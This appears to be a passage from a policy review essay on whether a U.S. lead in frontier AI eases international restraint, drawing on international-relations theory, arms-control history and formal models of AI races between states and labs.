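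Restraint is a different kind of good, because it requires every state that could build a dangerous system to hold back. While only American companies can build one, an American decision is enough. Once Chinese companies can build one too, Washington has to persuade or compel Beijing to hold back. The willingness to pay that Kindleberger described then matters much less, and the power to compel matters more.

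The theory fits economic history poorly. Krasner's own version explained only three of the six periods he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared the classical gold standard, the interwar years and the post-war monetary system, and found that dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable system.

American decline also turned out to be much smaller than most of these scholars had thought. The American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter by 1975, but much of that was due to other countries recovering from the war, and the fall had mostly levelled off by the end of the 1980s. Robert Keohane later conceded that the title of his 1984 book, *After Hegemony*, was premature. Announcing the end of American dominance in AI after a few months of benchmark scores could be the same mistake.

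### Rules that outlast the leader

Keohane named hegemonic stability theory but did not believe it. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) objected that the theory considered only who would supply international rules and ignored why states would want them. One reason they want rules is that under a working agreement, officials exchange data, meet often and learn what their counterparts intend, which makes the next bargain easier. States would lose these benefits if the rules collapsed, so they may keep the rules going after the state that set them up has weakened.

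He supported this with an economic model in which colluding firms need much better conditions to start cooperating than to continue. International rules may have the same inertia, which Keohane used to explain why post-war economic institutions did not collapse along with American dominance in the 1970s.

If he is right, the United States should use a lead in AI to set up shared rules early, while it has the most to offer. Inspections or incident reports that China accepted reluctantly at first might become useful enough to keep. But inertia can only preserve institutions that already exist, and the United States and China have hardly any for AI.

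Keohane also expected secretive governments to have more trouble cooperating, because outsiders can't judge whether they will keep their word. This is an obvious difficulty with Beijing, and in AI it extends to American companies, which guard their training methods from one another as well as from China. Keohane wrote that nobody knew how far rules could make up for lost dominance.

### Two large states instead of one

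Kindleberger's premise that no group could do the job is the weakest of the four. Snidal (1985) used simple models in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* to show that a hegemon's decline could even lead to a better and fairer result.

The earlier numbers show how this could happen. If two states that each receive 25% of the benefit replace the hegemon, and dozens of tiny states receive the rest, neither large state will pay 30 alone. But if they split the cost, each pays 15 for a net gain of 10. Each also knows that if it stops paying, the other will too. If a second improvement also costs 30 but is worth 70, the old hegemon would have refused to pay for it because it would have received only 28. The two large states receive 35 between them, so they pay for that improvement as well.

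Thomas Schelling used the term "k-group" for a set of states small enough that each can make its contribution depend on the others'. The United States and China could be a k-group of two for frontier AI, because either could wreck an agreement by leaving it. On this view, restraint doesn't require American dominance, and a second strong state may be useful because it has enough at stake to contribute its share.

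The analogy has a serious weakness. Public-goods models assume that a state cares only about its own costs and benefits, but in a security rivalry, a state also cares whether its rival gains more. If mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side but leaves China permanently in second place, Beijing may refuse it despite the gain. A k-group also depends on each member seeing what the others contribute, and AI development is hard to observe.

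### Does one great power bring peace?

Dominance might also make restraint easier by removing the rivalry that makes states race. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that a world with one great power is durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state starts a contest for leadership because none can hope to win, and that the leader has reason to calm disputes among the others. He thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest in leading.

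Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, disagreed with Wohlforth about how long American dominance would last. He expected other great powers to emerge and challenge the United States. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he argued that a change in the number of great powers did not weaken the theory behind this forecast. China's rise fits Waltz's forecast better than Wohlforth's, although it took longer than Waltz's supporters expected in the early 1990s.

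Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, attacked the claim about peace. He counted wars between states since 1816, taking each year of each great power as one observation:

| System | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war | New wars per great-power year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several great powers, 1816–1945 | 791 | 143 | 18% | 4.2% |
| Two, 1946–1989 | 88 | 14 | 16% | 3.4% |
| One, 1990–2011 | 22 | 13 | 59% | 18.2% |

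The 59% figure depends entirely on one country's wars, because there was only one great power. Wohlforth (2012) called it a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan" and pointed out that, by nearly every other measure, the period was the most peaceful since the modern state system began. He is right about the overall level of violence.

Monteiro's explanation of who fights is more useful than his percentages. In the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. When there is only one great power, a small state it threatens has no such protector, so it may try to arm itself, and the dominant power may attack to prevent that. Monteiro also argued that a dominant state faces few outside limits on its ambitions. It can defend the existing order, try to change it in its own favour or withdraw. Wohlforth conceded that peace among the major powers depends partly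 on this choice.

Even the leading defender of unipolarity accepts that a dominant state won't necessarily behave well. Dominance gives the state more freedom to choose whether to restrain itself.

### The case for an American lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for dominance in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He first argued, in a version of the slack view, that a two-year lead would leave months for safety work, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. He also argued that a lead would give America bargaining power, which it could use to impose safety rules on other countries in exchange for giving them a share of the benefits.

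Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage by building quickly, securing its supply chain and denying chips to its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority as a threat and access to AI's benefits as a reward. More and more countries would join, until the remaining adversaries found it better to accept the same terms. Both men drew on the precedent of nuclear policy, under which states that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power.

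The American lead in models is about eight months, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. His argument therefore requires the United States to lengthen the lead before using it, either by building faster or by tightening controls on China.

The nuclear precedent gives little support to the argument about bargaining. Washington and Moscow drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and submitted identical texts in 1967, much as a k-group would. In 1998, when the United States was at its most dominant, it failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

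### Why a rival might not accept it

The most direct objection is that a state facing domination will resist it. Wohlforth answers that balancing against an overwhelming leader costs too much. That may be true for most countries, but China can afford to build its own chips and models and is doing so.

China would also have to believe that a dominant America would leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible. Patell and Guest worry that an adversary might attack first if it expects AI to give America the power to destroy its sovereignty, even if that expectation is wrong.

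A promise is believable if the country making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. For example, if America would gain 10 today by exploiting its advantage over China but lose 20 in damaged reputation, Beijing can trust its promise of restraint. If AI raises the gain to 200 and the loss stays at 20, Beijing can no longer trust the same promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A related problem is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promised restraint may have a successor who did not, or overwhelming power may change what he wants.

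They are less pessimistic once they allow for uncertainty. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give a state decisive power, a 50% chance that America would get it first in that case, and a 20% chance that America would then use it against China. The combined risk is 5%. Persuading Beijing that the last figure is only 10% would cut the risk to 2.5%, which might be enough to prevent a desperate response, even though America's promise of restraint would be far from certain.

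American talk about AI makes such persuasion harder. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. That gives American readers a reason to stay ahead, but a Chinese official would reasonably take it as a warning that second place may be permanent. The fact that private companies build these systems does not make persuasion much easier. Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

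### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

A lead makes restraint easier only if the leader uses it to slow down, and the record in AI is mixed. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. China was more than a year behind, but no leading developer agreed to the pause, probably because American companies were competing mainly with one another. But OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and might not have done so with a competitor close behind.

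The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that dominance makes restraint easier. During its nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, the United States did only modest work on this far more powerful weapon. President Truman ordered a larger effort in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Restraint ended as the lead shrank, as the slack view predicts. But the earlier work was slow partly because American scientists had no workable design and many had returned to universities after the war. During the monopoly, the United States also expanded its stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs from a handful to well over a hundred.

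The secrets behind a technological lead can also leak to rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He concluded that a developer should not put off safety work in the hope of having a lead at the end in which to do it, because rival teams would be close behind. Rivals seem even more likely to be close behind AI companies, whose models anyone can query.

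Another objection is that if AI became as capable as Aschenbrenner expects, the officials and executives who controlled the leading system might escape the checks that limit them now. Defenders of an American lead reply that an authoritarian government with the same system would be worse, and that a democracy at least has courts and elections. That is a good argument for preferring an American lead to a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that either country would be safe with a monopoly. Amodei's coalition would reduce the danger only if its other members could actually block a decision by Washington.

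### Four attempts at restraint

History offers few cases in which powerful states tried to limit a dangerous technology. These four differ in who was ahead and in how easily states could check one another:

| Case | Who was ahead | What it limited | How states checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, with a nuclear monopoly | All nuclear weapons and dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would have run facilities and inspected for secret ones | The Soviet Union refused |
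| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | United States had a large, advanced programme; nuclear forces near parity | The American offensive programme, then other countries' under a 1972 convention | No inspections | America destroyed its stock; the Soviet Union cheated |
| SALT I, 1972 | Neither by much | Missile launchers and missile defences | Each side's own satellites | The limits largely held, but warheads multiplied |
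| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | United States and European Community, the main producers | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the atmosphere | Countries phased out nearly all production |

### The Baruch Plan

People were unusually open to radical ideas just after the Second World War. Hatz describes research on the period from 1944 to 1951, when serious people proposed that nations hand nuclear technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous work. The United States, which alone had the bomb, formally offered one version of this. Its dominance led at least to a proposal, since a state with nothing to give up could not have made the offer.

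The main trouble was the order of the steps. The United States proposed to keep its bombs until the control system was working, and to let no country veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first. Each side was asking the other to take the risk. After disarming, the United States would still have known how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have given up its chance to learn.

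Dominance therefore made the plan look unfair to the state that had to accept it. But it isn't clear that a weaker America would have done better. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around the Soviet Union on any terms. One study in Hatz's review attributes the plan's failure to the growing Cold War, secrecy and domestic politics, as well as worries about sovereignty. An AI proposal that let America keep its best systems until China had submitted to inspection would probably look unfair to China for the same reason.

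### SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks ended in May 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. One agreement froze launchers for five years, at 1,054 land-based missiles for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, though the United States had more bombers and warheads. A separate treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites. By then neither side could win a nuclear war, and both could save money by giving up the attempt.

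This is the strongest example for the parity view, though the agreement covered only areas where neither side had much of an advantage. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. Both countries then put several warheads on a single missile, and their warhead totals rose through the 1970s. Rivals near parity may agree to limits in areas where they are roughly equal and keep competing in the areas the agreement leaves out.

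Satellites may explain the timing as well as parity does. In 1946 nobody could count missiles or bomb factories from outside, but by 1972 each side could photograph the other's launchers without permission. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 helps to separate the two explanations. The United States then had roughly six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where outsiders could detect tests fairly well. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Parity was evidently not necessary for an agreement, while the ability to check compliance shaped what both treaties covered.

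### Biological weapons

President Nixon gave up offensive biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The United States had one of the most advanced programmes in the world but sacrificed little by ending it, so the decision is a weaker example of restraint by a leading power than it appears. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and biological weapons were unpredictable on a battlefield. They were also cheap, so an American programme risked showing poorer countries how to build a weapon that could threaten the United States.

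The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. American restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back, and for years Washington could not prove the cheating.

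A different weapon provided the security that made this restraint possible. A state that gave up the most capable AI would need some comparable reassurance. A country might well decide that it loses little by forgoing a narrow ability, such as designing pathogens. It's much harder to see what would replace a system that is useful for nearly everything.

### The Montreal Protocol

Hegemonic stability theory fits the ozone agreement better than it fits any of the weapons cases. American officials estimated that cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if America acted alone. The agreement also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so countries with large markets could compel others to join.

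But the United States did not achieve the result alone. The European Community was at least as large a producer, and Britain and France resisted deep cuts before agreeing to a compromise. Two large producers and their companies could settle most of the problem between them, which is closer to Snidal's account than to Kindleberger's. Richer countries later paid poorer ones to switch.

Several other things made success likely. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and chemical companies could develop substitutes. No government thought that its survival depended on refrigerants. Cheating could also be detected from far away. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which later work traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The protocol offers little guidance on restraining a technology that states want for their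 armed forces, because it mostly required switching to slightly different products at a modest cost.

### How much these cases can show

American dominance was not enough to get the Baruch Plan accepted, but states did agree to the test ban while the United States was far ahead. Parity did not stop the growth in warheads. Whichever state was ahead, agreements lasted better where states could check compliance from outside each other's territory.

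These four cases can't show how much difference a lead makes. Each involves a different technology and different leaders, and all four are famous, so they leave out quiet successes and proposals that went nowhere. Isolating the effect of dominance would require rerunning 1946 with two nuclear powers. Scholars of the Baruch Plan call this the n=1 problem, according to Hatz. The hydrogen bomb and Nixon's decision fit the view that dominance makes restraint easier, but both were unilateral decisions.

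### Where AI differs from warheads

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken both sides' use of these cases:

- An atomic bomb does not help to design the next one, whereas an AI system may, which makes even a small lead more valuable to the leader and more frightening to everyone else.
- A thief can copy a model's weights in full. Stealing a bomb design still left the Soviet Union with years of work to produce the uranium and plutonium.
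- Governments built the first bombs, while private companies build frontier AI. A president who agrees to a limit has to impose it on firms that lose money by it.
- Nuclear material is radioactive and chips are not, so hidden chips are harder to detect.
- Hiroshima convinced nearly everyone that the bomb was dangerous. Governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Nuclear powers could reach a point where more weapons added little, and this is the difference from AI that matters most for the parity view. Once each superpower could destroy the other after absorbing an attack, it could tolerate being somewhat behind, which allowed the Soviet Union and the United States to accept unequal numbers in 1972. Nobody has identified a comparable level for AI. Two countries with equally good models might both fear that the next model will decide the contest, and equality would then give them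 no reason to stop. For this reason, one study that Hatz reviews predicts no broad agreement until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

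## Whether closer competitors take more risk

There are too few historical cases to isolate the effect of a lead, so economists and political scientists have also built formal models of racing, in which they can change the gap between two rivals and keep everything else the same. The models give different answers on whether a narrow gap is dangerous, largely because they make different assumptions about what a competitor can do when it is behind. None of them gives a forecast, since nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

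### A race that the highest score wins

The best-known model is the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and three numbers describe them:

- Capability, $c$, is how good a team is at building AI.
- The safety level, $s$, runs from 0 to 1 and is the amount of care a team takes. It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if it wins. Otherwise there is a disaster.
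- Enmity, $e$, is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. If $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is $c-s$, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's margin in capability over the second team. To win, the second team has to take less care than the leader by slightly more than $\Delta$. Its AI would then work with probability $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-e)$. The leader can add precautions until these two are equal, and any further care would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it:

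$$s-\Delta = s(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The safety level can't go above 1, so a margin of $e$ or more makes the leader perfectly safe. With $e=0.5$, a leader with a narrow margin of 0.05 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. With a wide margin of 0.4 it chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%.

This is the purest form of the slack view. It is hard to apply to the American lead, though, because $\Delta$ measures a lead relative to the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them would save 16 months of work, an eight-month lead gives $\Delta = 0.5$. If it would save only four months, the same lead gives $\Delta = 2$, and the leader has no reason to take any risk.

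### More teams and more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with the highest enmity, $e=1$, whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
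| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is just behind another can see that taking slightly less care would put it in front. If it didn't know its position, it couldn't tell whether this would change the result, because it might be far ahead or far behind.

Both findings have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. Adding teams then makes a weak team less likely to win, which can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting. And if enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

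AI developers are already close to the situation in the bottom row of the table, since benchmarks rank every public model within days of its release. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging mergers to reduce the number of teams. That might work among American companies, but mergers between American and Chinese companies are hard to imagine.

### When a small lead settles little

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to two assumptions in the earlier model. One is that even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. The other is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their preliminary draft, which preceded a 2024 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, two competitors have a chance of winning that depends on their lead in performance, $d$, and on how decisive the race is, $m$. The standard formula of this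 type is

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)}$$

With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 62% of the time if $m=5$ and more than 99% of the time if $m=50$. The earlier model is the case in which $m$ is infinite.

They find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise the chance of victory. They also find that when capabilities are revealed, rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart and race harder if they discover that they are close. The harm outweighs the benefit only when the race is very decisive. When it is moderately decisive, it is often safer if both sides know how their capabilities compare.

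Emery and colleagues therefore disagree with the earlier model about information but agree with it about closeness. Competitors still cut more corners, and risk still rises, as their capabilities become more alike. Risk also rises if the loser's system can do harm as well as the winner's, because the loser is usually the weaker team, which takes less care, and because each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

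A small lead in AI seldom seems to determine who wins today, since leading companies overtake one another every few months. It might do so if AI sped up AI research enough for a small lead to grow quickly. On this model, the United States and China would do better to be open with each other about their capabilities now than to wait until one of them is close to such a speedup.

### A follower that gambles

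A closer race can also be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn how to avoid the danger, but its rival may win in the meantime.

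Whether closer competitors take more risk depends on how capable the follower is and on enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. If the follower is weak or doesn't much mind losing, it holds back until it has caught up. A narrower gap then raises the risk, because a second state starts deploying. But if the follower is fairly capable and hates losing, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner near the end of a race, who gives up if far behind, can win only by cutting across the field if somewhat behind, and can win honestly if level.

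A simplified version with a single attempt shows why. Suppose the follower loses $e$, its enmity, if its rival wins and 1 if there is a disaster. If it waits, its rival is sure to win. If it deploys an unready system, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster. Its expected loss is $e$ from waiting and $0.2+0.5e$ from deploying, so it deploys if $e$ is above 0.4. Now suppose it has caught up and has a 50% chance of winning if it waits and a 60% chance if it deploys, again with a 20% chance of disaster. Its expected loss is now $0.5e$ from waiting and $0.2+0.2e$ from deploying, so it deploys only if $e$ is above two thirds. A state with an enmity of 0.5 would therefore take the risk when behind but wait when level.

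Armstrong and colleagues miss this danger because the second team in their model never builds anything, so its desperation can add risk only by pushing the leader to take less care.

China is a capable follower, so in this model much depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. China has no visible state programme to reach superintelligence first, which suggests that Beijing doesn't yet regard coming second as close to a catastrophe. The model also implies that moderately effective export controls could backfire. Adding only a few months to China's lag could leave it both able to gamble and desperate enough to do so, whereas a much larger setback might lead it to give up the race.

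Making a technology safer can also make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, states hold back from the most powerful version only while it is risky enough to deter them. If the chance that it causes a disaster falls from 18% to 16%, both states start using it whatever their position, which raises the overall risk. Further safety improvements then lower the risk again. Stafford and colleagues assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour, so their results describe something close to the best case.

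### Racing and pacing above a safety threshold

The models so far end when somebody wins. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a competition that never ends, which is closer to how AI companies behave. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1.

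The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has gone past this threshold. It is zero until that firm crosses the threshold, and from then on disaster strikes at a rate that never falls as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate, $\beta$.

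Fudenberg and Koh ask when racing or pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. The last column uses their example values of $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, with $g=0.5$:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
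| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, both would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. In the middle range, both prefer to pace together. But if one firm races regardless, the other loses $(1-g)\alpha$ of its growth by slowing down. That loss is greater than the hazard it avoids, so it races too. This resembles the stag hunt. Above the upper limit of this range, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

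These limits are high. If time is in years, a hazard of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in the first year, and even then the firms in the example would be only just willing to pace. They have a lot to give up, since their profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both race. Faster safety research makes them willing to pace at lower hazards. If $g$ rises to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing.

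In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm and catching up adds no danger. The leader may therefore pause until the follower catches up, after which they advance together at the speed of safety research. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting, so it races forever to keep its lead.

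In this model, risk-taking is therefore easier to reduce when the race is closer, and the leader gives up its lead to reduce it. Washington and Amodei, by contrast, want the United States to keep its lead.

### Hidden progress

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, $L$, between the moment a firm develops a capability and the moment its rival can see it. A firm that cheats races at speed 1 instead of $g$ for the whole delay, so by the time its rival notices, it has a lead of $L(1-g)$. With $g=0.5$ and a delay of six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

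If the hazard is low, pacing is impossible however short the delay. If it is very high, pacing works with any delay. Between those extremes, cheating pays once the delay exceeds a certain length. Both firms might therefore benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models.

This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because competitors use the information differently in the two cases. The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so when they learn that a rival is close, they can use that only to decide how much care to give up. Firms that compete year after year can respond when they see a rival cheat, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Exchanging capability figures could therefore do harm without an agreement but help to sustain an existing one.

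Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and say only in a footnote that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. The results may not carry over, because in their model a rival's lead only lowers a firm's profits, whereas a government may fear that the other side's lead will end its independence. A government with that fear would be far less willing to pause and wait for a competitor to catch up.

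### Three labs that share a hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three equal labs divide their compute among customers, safety research and capability research during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three own, and finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

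A racing lab has two reasons to go faster than the group would choose. It counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other labs bear the rest, and it hopes to take the prize from them. A common rule that sets one research share for every lab removes both:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
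| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest for the prize seems to be the main cause, accounting on average for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Its share depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference, but if the labs first have to count the full hazard they create, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39%. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger.

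All of these figures rest on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore takes the 18-month race as given and estimates how much slower a common rule would be. With a catastrophe probability of 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, no strength of contest can explain why the labs would race that hard.

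One lab acting alone can reduce the risk only a little. If one of the three adopts the research share of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring. In theory, open publication would reduce the risk much more. If every lab published each finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, labs publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

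The model assumes equal labs, so it doesn't directly test a wider gap, but its formula for the prize gives a hint. Applied to two competitors, the formula implies that one more month of lead raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points when they are level and by 1.7 points when it is already eight months ahead, so an eight-month lead would hardly reduce the temptation to speed up. With a three-year lead, another month adds less than half a point.

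### The White House Accord in this model

Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because every lab would still gain as much from speed as before. The accord could reduce risk by making companies take more care. But if every lab put 25% of its compute into safety research instead of 5%, the labs would feel safer and race faster. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule on speed also applied. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern of compensation between states.

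The conclusion follows almost directly from the model's set-up, because the accord contains no speed limit and nothing else in the model can stop a lab. A real auditor or board might hold up a dangerous system, which would slow its developer, and Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. Still, the model gives a good reason not to count the accord as a step towards pacing.

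### People in a laboratory race

Models assume that players calculate, so experiments are useful for seeing what people do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of participants choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and earned them a larger immediate payoff. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

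Players who won or tied risked a setback if they had made Unsafe choices. The risk rose in proportion to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The two researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These analyses were exploratory, so the results are more suggestions for further study than confirmed effects.

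The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so in the next round were about 1.9 times as high. This effect appeared in every version of the analysis.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But that result was barely statistically significant ($p=0.048$), and it was not significant ($p=0.113$) in an analysis that left out first-round choices. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. Position also depended on earlier choices, since a participant fell behind by playing Safe while the other played Unsafe. A better test would assign some people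 to start behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled players who copy successful strategies. The model reproduces the broad differences among the three groups, but this is limited support for it, because it fits best when success has little effect on what players copy and they often switch strategies at random.

The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides. The participants were also ordinary people playing for modest stakes, so their behavior is weak evidence of how governments would act. But if competitors imitate caution as well as risk-taking, a state that can show its rival it is being careful may lead the rival to be somewhat more careful too.

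### A pause out of self-interest

Several of the models above assume that losing the race is at worst as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues drop the upper limit on the cost of disaster, and it can then be in a state's own interest to stop. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and let $C$ be the cost of losing control of superintelligence. A state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on $C$ and on the gap, there are four possible situations:

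| Name | Leader | Follower | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races | The gap is small and the states fear defeat more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Pauses if the other does | Pauses if the other does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being exploited |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader fears catastrophe; the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think the cost of catastrophe is very high |

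A simplified calculation shows roughly how large $C$ has to be for a joint pause to be better than racing alone. Suppose the states are level, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone is sure to win. Racing alone is then worth $0.85-0.15C$. A joint pause is worth 0.5, because each state keeps an even chance of a safe victory later. The pause is better if $C$ is above about 2.3. If the loser gets 0.3 because some benefits spill over, the pause is worth 0.65 and is better if $C$ is above about 1.3.

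The case for a moratorium depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk. At that risk, a moratorium is justified if $C$ exceeds 2.3, and anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put $C$ far higher. With a 1% risk, $C$ would have to exceed 49. Governments that want to race and researchers who want to stop may therefore disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be.

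A high $C$ is also not enough to make a state pause if its rival keeps racing. In the simplified version, a state that pauses alone still faces the 15% risk from its rival's system and gives up its own chance to win. So it would race too, however much it feared the outcome. The two states are then in the Trust situation, where each needs to know what the other is doing.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' view of the danger is moving in the right direction. They cite open letters from scientists and a survey in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. This is good evidence about public opinion but much weaker evidence about what the two presidents believe. In their model, states that are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence have more reason to pause, so rapid progress could make a moratorium harder to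 agree on just as it becomes more urgent.

### When a narrower gap is dangerous

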